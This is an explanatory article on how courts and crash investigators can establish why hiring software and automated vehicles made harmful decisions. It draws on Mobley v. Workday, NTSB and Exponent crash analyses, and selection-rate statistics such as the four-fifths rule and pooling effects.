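# Explaining hiring-algorithm and self-driving-car decisions after harm: what the evidence can establish

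## What an investigation has to find out

Employers use software to sort job applications, and companies run cars with nobody at the wheel. HireVue, which sells AI hiring tools, says seven in ten companies use AI in human resources and recruitment, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. When one of these systems turns away a strong candidate or injures someone, a court, a regulator or a crash investigator has to work out what drove the decision and whether that basis was acceptable. Computer scientists study the first question in a research field called explainable AI. The second is a matter of law and judgement, and even a perfect account of the decision's causes does not settle it.

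Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a finance degree and years of IT and customer-service work, applied at 12:55 a.m. to be a customer services specialist at Unum, an insurer, and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. The application went through software from Workday, a business-software company. These are Mobley's allegations, not findings, in the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*. Judge Rita Lin recounts them in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

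In Santa Monica, California, in 2026, a student got out of the last of five cars queuing at an intersection near an elementary school. She went towards the front of that car and crossed the road quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. A driverless car belonging to Waymo, a robotaxi company, was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its front-right headlight and stopped almost at once. This sequence comes from the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, adds that the student reported minor injuries. Anyone investigating the crash will want to know whether the car should have braked sooner or approached the queue more slowly.

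### Five questions

Someone investigating either case has five separate things to find out.

1. **What happened?** Which software handled the application, and when? Where was the student when the car began to brake?
2. **Which factors changed the outcome?** Would the application have survived with a later graduation year? Would the car have stopped in time if the Suburban had not been there?
3. **Was this a pattern?** Do other applicants like Mobley fail in the same way, and do other cars from the same fleet brake too late beside queues?
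4. **Was the ground, or the trade-off, acceptable?** An employer may reject people for lacking a licence but not for being fifty. A car may accept some risk in order to get anywhere at all, but how much?
5. **Who answers for it?** The candidates include the employer, the software vendor, the car's operator and individual employees.

An explanation describes which inputs, rules or internal steps led a system to a particular decision. It directly answers the question about factors, but only partly helps answer the other four questions.

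Investigators find out what happened mostly from records. In Santa Monica, these came from a school surveillance camera and the car's own cameras. When nobody saw what happened, investigators may have to rely on an explanation from the car instead of a witness. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, calls this the "Molly problem", in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly who is crossing the road alone, and no one sees it. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, suggest that an account of what the vehicle observed, and of the road rules and signs it acted on, would give investigators clues to the cause. But if the software never registered Molly, an account built from its observations will omit her too, and investigators will need physical evidence to establish that she was there.

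An explanation of one rejection can't establish a pattern, because that takes many decisions. In the 2024 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin contrasted Mobley's hundred-odd rejections with an earlier suit against Uber, in which the plaintiff had pointed only to his own dismissal and the judge had refused to infer a disparity from a single data point. An explanation can still suggest a pattern if it traces the rejection to a rule that the software applies to everyone, because the same rule has probably affected other applicants.

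### Inside a hiring screen

An applicant typically clicks on an advertisement, goes to the employer's page on a vendor's platform, and uploads a résumé or types in the details. Some employers add a personality test or another assessment. The software parses the résumé, which means turning free text into fields such as skills, dates and degrees, and compares those fields with the job posting. It then produces a match score or a ranking. The employer may set a cut-off below which applications go no further, and a recruiter reviews the rest.

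Workday told the court that one such tool, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the application, determines how far they overlap, and reports the result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". It also said that employers can switch the tool off (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025).

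Employers can use software for more than résumé matching. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* describes tools for almost every stage of hiring, from the sites where recruiters look for candidates to the analysis of interview transcripts. Many of these tools use supervised machine learning, in which developers fit a model to past examples and then apply it to new people. If the past examples are performance reviews or salaries, the model may treat the effects of a biased workplace as differences in competence. An investigator can't find that fault by examining one applicant's résumé, however closely.

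An investigator has to find out which tool, if any, was used on the application. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of Workday's court filings by the small news site Bot Mutiny, lists three disputed features. Workday says that two different companies built them and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them.

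An investigation also has to find out whether a recruiter made the actual decision. Workday argues that employers decide for themselves and that nobody has shown that its tools evaluated most of the applications at issue, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). On that view, a recruiter may have weighed a "low" score, glanced at it or never opened it. Lin took a broader view in the 2025 order, reasoning that even if the software cannot reject anybody by itself, a person with a "low" score could count as having missed out on a recommendation, because Mobley claims that the software takes part in the decision.

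A rejection email sent at 1:50 a.m. suggests that no recruiter read the application, but it does not show why the applicant was rejected. A simple filter written by the employer, such as one that checks for a required licence, can reject applicants overnight just as a learned model can.

### Inside an automated driving system

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged. In the traditional design, it works in stages. Perception turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects, and localisation determines the car's position. Prediction estimates where other road users will go next. The planner then chooses a path by weighing goals such as safety, progress and obeying traffic rules, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

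In *2.8 Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze show why prediction matters with the example of a car about to turn left while two others approach. A system that reacted only to distance would respond to the nearer car, which looks more dangerous but will clear the crossing point before the turning car gets there. The turning car should give way to the farther one, which may reach the crossing point at the same time as it does.

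To explain why the car hit her, an investigation has to find out what happened at each of these stages. In a crash like the one in Santa Monica, perception might detect the student late because a large vehicle hides her. Perception might work, but prediction might treat her as someone who will wait at the kerb. The planner might have a correct forecast but give too little weight to the chance that people step out between stopped cars. It is also possible that every stage works properly and the car still has too little distance to stop. Each of these would need a different repair, except that the last might need none.

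An end-to-end model is a single learned network that turns sensor data into driving actions, without separately designed perception and planning stages. There may be no object list to inspect and no written weighting of safety against progress. Omeiza and Kunze note that such systems need a separate "explainer" model. Because nobody can read the driving model directly, the explainer computes a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the decision. Staged systems are only somewhat easier to inspect, since their perception usually relies on neural networks that are just as hard to read, but investigators can at least check what passed from one stage to the next.

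People can make the decisive judgement in self-driving car cases too, even when the driver's seat is empty. According to the NTSB, on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Analysing the car's neural networks might help explain why the software requested help, but it would not reveal the agent's answer.

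### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the decision, and plausible if it sounds right to the person who hears it. ITPro reports that Jill Hughes, who joined Mobley's lawsuit, said some of her rejections cited a minimum requirement that she actually met. The message may have been boilerplate and she was rejected for some other reason, which would make the explanation plausible but unfaithful. Or the software may have misread her résumé and scored her as lacking the requirement, in which case the explanation would be faithful even though the decision was wrong.

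Researchers can test faithfulness by changing an input and checking whether the system's behaviour shifts as the explanation implies. They test plausibility by asking people to judge the explanation. Omeiza and Kunze report that research on autonomous driving has mostly evaluated explanations with user studies, so much of it measures whether people find an explanation clear or reassuring. Those results are useful for designing a passenger display but of little use to a crash investigator.

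A counterfactual is a statement of what the system would have decided if a specified fact had been different. For example, if the résumé had shown a graduation year of 2010 instead of 1995, the score would have been "good" instead of "low". This is the most natural way to explain which factors changed the outcome, and anyone with access to the software can in principle test it. Investigators need to choose the altered fact with some care, because changing the graduation year while leaving thirty years of jobs in place produces a résumé that no real person has.

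### Whether the ground was acceptable

US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate job-related justification. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's disparate-treatment claims because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Awareness of the effects alone would not have been enough. The court let his disparate-impact claims proceed. To prove disparate impact, a plaintiff has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and show that the practice caused the disparity. An explanation of one decision can help identify the practice and establish causation, but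 it does not measure the disparity.

Proxies make this harder. A proxy is an apparently neutral input that carries information about a protected trait. An employment gap can be a proxy for disability, because people who have been ill or disabled are more likely to have gaps. Mobley's résumé listed Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, and a graduation date of 1995. Workday says that its technology looks only at qualifications and not at race or age. That could be true of a model that penalises early graduation dates, even though a model can pick up the link between those dates and age. Lin expected graduation years to serve as a stand-in for age when the parties searched for older applicants to notify about the lawsuit.

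Finding that a hiring screen relied on an irrelevant factor shows that the screen is bad, but it does not yet show discrimination, because the factor may be unrelated to any protected group. Suppose a parser garbles résumés laid out in two columns, so everyone who uses that layout gets a low score. The layout has nothing to do with the job, and a strong candidate who is scored down for it has good reason to be angry. But the low scores are not disparate treatment, and they become disparate impact only if the layout is more common in some protected group.

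The outcome alone does not show whether a decision was good or bad. A qualified applicant may lose to a better one, and a car that brakes as soon as anyone could reasonably expect may still hit a person who appears a few metres ahead. To judge a decision fairly, investigators need to establish what information the system had, or should have had, at the time, and what else it could have done with it. In the two Waymo cases, a student was hurt in Santa Monica even though the car braked, while nobody was hurt in Austin even though the car drove past a school bus's extended stop arms.

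Some decisions depend on a trade-off that someone set in advance. A self-driving car that drove very slowly past every line of stopped cars would hit fewer pedestrians but would frustrate the drivers behind it. An explanation may show how much weight the car's planning software gave to making progress, but not how much weight it should have given.

### Who answers for it

Omeiza and colleagues distinguish accountability from liability and responsibility. Liability is legal or financial responsibility. Accountability includes responsibility but also requires explaining one's actions, and unlike responsibility it cannot be shared. These ideas are harder to apply to automated driving, because perception, planning and control may each depend on different parties, and a gap can open between them.

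Hiring software can create a similar gap. At a hearing in Mobley's case, Lin asked Workday to suppose that a vendor knowingly sold employers a tool that screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college, without the employers' knowledge. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew what was happening. Lin reasoned that if the vendor couldn't be held liable either, nobody would be liable for the discrimination. She held that a vendor can be liable as the employer's agent when the employer has delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. A spreadsheet company would not be liable if an employer used its product to sort applicants by birth date, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

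An explanation of a hiring algorithm's decision can help establish who is responsible. An investigation should look to the employer if the software merely applied the employer's own rule, but the vendor bears more responsibility if a learned score largely determined the result.

### One rejection, one crash

Harm from a hiring algorithm usually cannot be seen in a single case, because the applicant gets a form email or no reply and does not know who else applied. Experts suggest that lawsuits are rare partly because many applicants do not know that employers use AI at all, according to a Reuters report that Boursorama published in French as *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. Brookings calls such harms individualised and hard to identify, and notes that proving discrimination would often require data on many candidates. Such data exist in enormous quantity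 and can clearly show a bias that no applicant could notice. Workday told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, which began in September 2020.

Investigators of a crash don't have to prove that harm occurred, because there is a victim and often video. But they have to get most of their evidence from one event, because the same circumstances may never recur. The Santa Monica collision, for example, depended on a student quickly crossing a particular gap in a queue. Some incidents do recur, though. Austin's school district has reported multiple incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since the start of the 2025–26 school year, so investigators there can compare cases much as they would in hiring.

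## What crash investigations have learned from vehicle records

A self-driving car can record a single crash in great detail. Ordinary cars store a little data too. After a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, investigators found between 8 and 15 seconds of it in the control modules that Volvo had built into the car. An automated driving system can also store how its software interpreted the scene, including the objects it detected, how it classified them, where it expected them to go and what path it chose in response. How much investigators can learn from this record depends on what the engineers decided to log, and on whether the manufacturer hands the record over and explains how to read it.

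### Tempe: an object that kept changing its label

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph. An operator was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down. Uber later changed the software, so the crash doesn't show how current cars behave. It is still worth studying because the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the software's outputs to a tenth of a second.

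Uber gave the investigators a dataset covering the car's 39 minutes on public roads and, at their request, a playback of the sensor data. The NTSB used these to build a timeline, which the table summarizes. Radar detected the woman first. The later labels came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
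| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
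| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer possible; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Hold ends; alarm sounds; plans a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted an object's path from its past movement and the usual goal of that kind of object. But whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the past movement. An object labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary. As the woman walked across the road, her label kept changing, and the software repeatedly went back to treating her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software applied the goal it gave to vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane, which was to travel along the lane. For over four seconds, it predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would move up the road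 beside the car, but never that she would cross.

Labeling the woman a pedestrian might have helped. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's measured speed to predict a crossing, but only if it kept detecting the person and kept the label. It never labeled the woman a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for jaywalking.

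The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to hold off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for harder or more abrupt braking than it normally allowed, with a limit of 7 metres per second squared, or about 0.7 g. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms might make the car swerve or brake violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the software would brake up to the limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, even if braking harder would have reduced the force of the crash. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

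The software reported no fault on that trip. It worked roughly as Uber had designed it to, so a search for a malfunction would have found nothing.

Investigators could explain all this because the software produced named intermediate outputs. People at Uber had defined a category called "other" and written down what the software should do with an object in it, so the NTSB could match each line of the log to a rule. The log shows a label changing and a prediction going back to "stationary", but only Uber's account of the design reveals that changing the label erased the object's history. That detail also made the repair obvious. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as it is allowed to even when it can't avoid a collision.

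The log also showed why the car began to slow about 1.5 seconds before impact, just as the woman came partly into its lane. It was slowing for a right turn on its route, following a plan it had generated 3.6 seconds before impact. Someone with only a graph of the car's speed might have concluded that it had detected her and responded weakly.

Video could also have misled investigators by making the woman's appearance seem sudden. She becomes visible on the forward cameras about two seconds before impact, but the radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Investigators who went to the site at the same hour could also see considerably better than the dash-camera recording suggested.

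The NTSB checked Uber's data on the car's motion against independent recordings from Volvo's own modules, and the two agreed. But Uber's system switched off Volvo's collision-avoidance features while it was driving, so Volvo's modules had no record of what those features might have detected. The investigators had to rely on Uber for the labels and predictions.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause, and said her phone had distracted her. The evidence came from a camera pointing into the car, which showed her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes or so, and for five of the last six seconds. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there among the contributing factors. In its findings, it treated the software's trouble with pedestrians as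 a known kind of limitation that Uber should have managed. That seems right to me for preventing crashes, since a company testing unfinished software has to expect it to fail.

### San Francisco: a collision on the wrong side of the car

On 2 October 2023 the driver of a Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent attached.

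Exponent traced the dragging to an error about where the car had been hit. The software located an impact by looking up where it had tracked nearby objects just beforehand. By then the woman was so close and so low that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although she was in front of it. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, pulling over into the outermost lane.

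The car was already in the outermost lane, so this mistake alone would not necessarily have made it move. But its map marked the edge of that lane incorrectly, and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not label or track them. The car eventually stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle.

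In the analysis that Cruise published, Exponent also found that the wrong position, not the label, affected the software's decision to pull over. The software had been losing and regaining the label "pedestrian" in the last second before impact, much as Uber's had in Tempe. But after a collision, Cruise's software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a person, so the label did not affect the decision. An investigator who had only the list of labels could easily have blamed the labeling.

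### The same data, two verdicts

There is more dispute about whether the car should have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had called for braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. It called for braking only 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either, since people take more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect.

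In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, used the same figure to argue that stopping in time was physically possible. He combined the timelines in the two reports and drew harsher conclusions. He points out that the industry promotes its cars partly on their superhuman reactions, so it is odd to excuse this one because a human would have been just as slow. Both sides accept the log but disagree about whether to compare the car with a competent person or with what a computer could have done, and more data would not settle that.

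Exponent concluded that the crash may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. But the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car reached her, which seems to have left plenty of time to brake before the 0.78-second deadline. There may be a good explanation, but outsiders can't check because the public copy omits much of the surrounding analysis as confidential.

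Koopman also notes that the Cruise car was accelerating towards the woman when she first walked across its lane, before she reached the Nissan's. Its speed rose from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph in the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane, because the software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman argues that the car may still have broken a California rule requiring drivers who approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action needed to keep the person safe. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they would hit each other.

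### Who gets to see the record

Exponent spent several days examining the data frame by frame using Webviz, a visualisation tool that Cruise had developed. It relied on Cruise's documents and engineers to understand how the software made decisions, and it reviewed Cruise's analysis of the crash. It also noted that it had not had time to evaluate every relevant part of the software's design. In its summary of the findings, Cruise describes Exponent's causal factors as consistent with its internal analysis. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if the two had worked from separate sources.

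The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, was not neutral either. Its clients included both Cruise and General Motors, as Smith (2024) noted for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none at General Motors.

The first hours after the crash show how a genuine recording can mislead. Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video that clearly showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before Cruise's car dragged her. At 12:16 a.m. the communications team drafted a statement for reporters that the car had stopped completely right after hitting her, unaware that this was untrue. A contractor at the scene had already seen blood and skin two or three car lengths behind the car. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, became available at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28. By then, an engineer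 had worked out what happened from data at the remote assistance centre and had told colleagues at 3:45.

Cruise then played, or tried to play, the long video in briefings with regulators, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of those meetings. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but the firm could not determine which video California's Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

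Even the police depended on Cruise for evidence. According to the report that Cruise published, officers let the company take the car away instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of the 14-second video. The car held the full record, while the video left out the dragging.

### Key Largo: the data Tesla said it did not have

The NTSB can ask a company for data as part of a federal investigation, but it does not decide who is liable, and US law bars its reports as evidence in a suit for damages. Victims who sue need to get the records themselves, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* did when they found some of the records on a chip.

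On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo survived. The car was using Autopilot, which controls steering and speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. That makes Autopilot driver assistance rather than an automated driving system, but the crash raises the same problem of who holds the evidence.

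The plaintiffs wanted the data from the moments before impact, but Tesla said it did not have them. The Spokesman-Review reports that a self-described hacker enlisted by the plaintiffs then found the data on a chip from the car. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

According to Electrek, the plaintiffs' expert, the engineer Alan Moore, told the court that the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" within minutes of the crash, received an acknowledgement, and then unlinked its own copy. Tesla's earlier answer was wrong, but that alone does not show whether someone concealed the data or failed to look properly.

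The hacker used the data to make an annotated video of what he says Autopilot detected. According to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, the video shows the system plotting a path straight through the parked vehicle. Damage to the car and witness testimony can establish that the car failed to stop, but not what path its software had planned. The video does not explain why the software plotted that path. It is also one person's rendering of raw data, and because he did not testify, the court had to rely on others to vouch for what the data meant.

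*Highly Automated Vehicles* (Sumwalt, 2019), the NTSB chairman's testimony to the US Senate, lists the need for more robust data recorders among the lessons of a fatal Tesla crash in 2016.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the trial evidence more than supported it.

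Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July 2026 several outside parties filed briefs supporting it, including the legal advocacy group Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and Florida's attorney general, with support from Alabama and Georgia. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the states want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, which would be about $128 million on the figures above. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. It summarises the Chamber's brief as opposing the size of the punitive award and a duty to fit non-standard safety features, arguments that do not depend on what the chip contained.

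### Austin and Santa Monica: records from outside the software

In the Austin school bus case, the most important record so far is the remote worker's incorrect answer of "No" to a question from the Waymo car. This intermediate step was a question and answer in plain English, so reading it requires no special software.

To understand the worker's mistake, investigators would still need to know what was on the screen at that moment, which may differ from what the car's cameras recorded. They would also want to know what the car would have done if no answer had come. The other incidents that Austin's school district reported would need a different explanation, unless workers gave wrong answers in those cases too.

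In the Santa Monica crash, the school's surveillance footage matters because Waymo does not control the camera. The footage can help establish when the student came out from behind the Suburban and how the car moved afterwards. Only Waymo's own records could show when the software first detected her, or whether the planner had already slowed the car because someone might be hidden in the queue. The NTSB's findings on the crash are preliminary, and a fuller account would be more useful if it included the time between the student becoming visible and the software detecting her.

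### Where the log runs out

A log can show what the software perceived, what it predicted and what it chose. An investigator can then use the design documents to trace the causes further back. In the Uber crash, a change in the woman's label made the software lose track of her movement, so it predicted no collision and the car did not brake in time. The timeline shows the label alternating between "vehicle" and "other" for about a second, but it doesn't show what in the lidar data caused each change.

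Investigators cannot trace the reasons beyond that point because the next step happened inside a component that engineers trained rather than wrote. Cruise's software is a clearer example. It used a deep-learning model to predict where people and vehicles would go. The log shows that the model predicted the woman would clear the car's lane in time, and that the car accelerated, but not whether her speed, her direction or something else in the scene produced that prediction. The decision to pull over, however, followed rules that somebody had written, so investigators could trace it to a badly placed object and a faulty map.

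Engineers can often fix a problem without explaining the output that caused it. Once Uber knew that the classifier's labels for the woman kept changing, it could stop those changes from erasing the record of her movement without knowing why they happened. But one log isn't enough to tell whether the classifier will make the same mistake with, say, a person pushing a wheelchair.

End-to-end models give investigators less to examine. If one had been driving in Tempe, the record might contain the raw sensor data, the path the model chose and the speed of the car. Investigators could find the woman in the radar data 5.6 seconds before impact and see the car begin to slow at 1.5 seconds. But they would have no labels or predictions, and they might never learn that the car was slowing for a turn.

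Developers can train such a model to output object labels as well as a path, so that words like "bicycle" would appear in the log again. Engineers built Uber's software so that an object's predicted path depended on its label, but in a single learned network, the label and the car's path may both come from the same internal calculations without either affecting the other. The log could then correctly list a pedestrian even though her presence had no effect on the car's path.

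## What outcome statistics show about deployed systems

Uber's log let investigators follow one decision from the first radar detection to the late braking. Nobody has published a comparable log for the software that handled Derek Mobley's applications. But a hiring screen makes the same kind of decision millions of times, so investigators don't need to examine the software to count who passes. These counts can make fair employers look biased if investigators compare the wrong applicants.

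### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a stage of hiring. If 1,000 women apply for a job and 300 reach the interview, their selection rate is 30%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 40% of the men reach the interview, and no group has a higher rate, the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75.

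Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies published in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure has an adverse impact. The rule helps investigators decide where to look, but it does not settle a case. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 may be able to show that the job requires what it tested for, and a procedure with a ratio of 0.85 may still be found to have an adverse impact if thousands of people applied.

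The ratio can mislead when few people apply. An employer that interviews two of four women and three of four men has a ratio of 0.67, but interviewing one more woman would bring it to 1. So lawyers also measure the gap in standard deviations to judge how easily chance could have produced it. One standard deviation is roughly the typical gap that chance would produce if both groups were equally likely to pass. US courts tend to take a gap of more than two or three standard deviations seriously.

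Standard deviations mislead in the opposite direction when very many people apply, because the same gap amounts to more standard deviations in a larger sample. Suppose a million people from each of two groups apply, with 30% of one group and 29.5% of the other getting through. The gap is almost 8 standard deviations, yet the impact ratio is 0.98. With about five and a half million applicants in each group, the same half-point gap would reach 18 standard deviations. An investigator needs to know both how large a gap is and how unlikely it is to be due to chance.

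### How two fair employers can produce a ratio of 0.43

Pooling applicants to different employers can make both measures badly misleading. In this example, employer 1 passes half of all its applicants and employer 2 passes a tenth.

| | Group A: applied | Group A: passed | Group B: applied | Group B: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 (passes 50%) | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Employer 2 (passes 10%) | 200 | 20 | 800 | 80 |
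| Both together | 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

The pooled impact ratio is 18 divided by 42, or 0.43, far below four-fifths. The gap is nearly 12 standard deviations, too large to attribute to chance. Yet neither employer treats the two groups differently. Group B does worse because most of its members applied to the employer that rejects nearly everyone.

In *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (2025), Borhani, an economist at the consultancy Charles River Associates, warns that improper aggregation of this kind can make a hiring tool appear to have a disparate impact. Borhani cites a 1975 study of graduate admissions at Berkeley. Women had a lower admission rate than men across the university, largely because they more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

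Pooling can also hide discrimination. Suppose that 800 people from group B now apply to employer 1 and 200 to employer 2, while group A does the reverse. Employer 1 passes 50% of group A and 35% of group B, and employer 2 passes 10% and 7%, so each employer has an impact ratio of 0.7. But the pooled pass rates are 29.4% for group B and 18% for group A, so group B seems to have the advantage.

This is a bigger problem when studying a software vendor than when studying a single employer. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, according to Bot Mutiny, and those organisations vary widely in how many applicants they reject.

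### Comparing applicants for the same job

The usual remedy is to compare people who applied for the same job. For each job, the analyst calculates how many members of group B would have passed if all applicants had had the same chance, then adds up these expected numbers and compares the total with the number who did pass. In the table, the expected number for group B is 100 at employer 1 and 80 at employer 2. The total of 180 equals the number who passed, so there is no disparity after this adjustment.

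The same method detects the discrimination that pooling hid in the earlier example. About 323 members of group B were expected to pass, but only 294 did, a shortfall of about four standard deviations. The method can also use data from jobs with few applicants. A vacancy with twelve applicants provides almost no evidence by itself, but a slight shortfall repeated across thousands of vacancies can be hard to explain as luck.

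Applicants for the same job may still differ in their qualifications. If the job needs a nursing licence and fewer members of one group have one, a fair screen will pass fewer people from that group. Analysts therefore control for qualifications by comparing applicants who have, for example, the same licence and similar experience.

The analyst has to choose those controls carefully. Leaving out a genuine requirement, such as the licence, would make the software look biased when it isn't. Controlling for something the software produced, such as a match score, can hide real bias. If the software unfairly gives one group low scores, that group may still fare as well as others when the analyst compares only people with a "low" score. It is harder to decide whether to control for employment gaps. Comparing only people with equally long gaps will hide much of the harm to people who were ill. But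 an employer might argue that recent experience matters for the job, and data on past rejections can't settle whether that is a good reason.

Paired tests, in which an auditor submits applications that differ in one detail, avoid much of this difficulty because the auditor decides what stays the same.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has tried to make employers publish outcome statistics. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website.

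The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so that Hispanic women, for example, have their own figures. Many tools produce a score instead of a pass or fail. For those, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, which are central to Mobley's lawsuit, or compare people with similar qualifications. The city's rules also let an employer rely in some circumstances on an audit that uses several employers' data. This helps employers with few applicants, but it brings back the pooling problem, because a ratio of 0.43 could come from a biased tool or from two fair employers whose data were combined.

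For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues searched employers' websites and found very few published audits. They could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. An employer with no published audit may be ignoring the law, may give recruiters enough say that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may not use such a tool. An employer whose audit turned out badly also has a motive to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published ratios probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

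Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day under the law, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The New York State Comptroller, however, found fault with the law's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025.

### *Mobley v. Workday*: from one man's rejections to a group

Mobley sued Workday on 21 February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. His evidence then was his own hundred or so rejections. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it.

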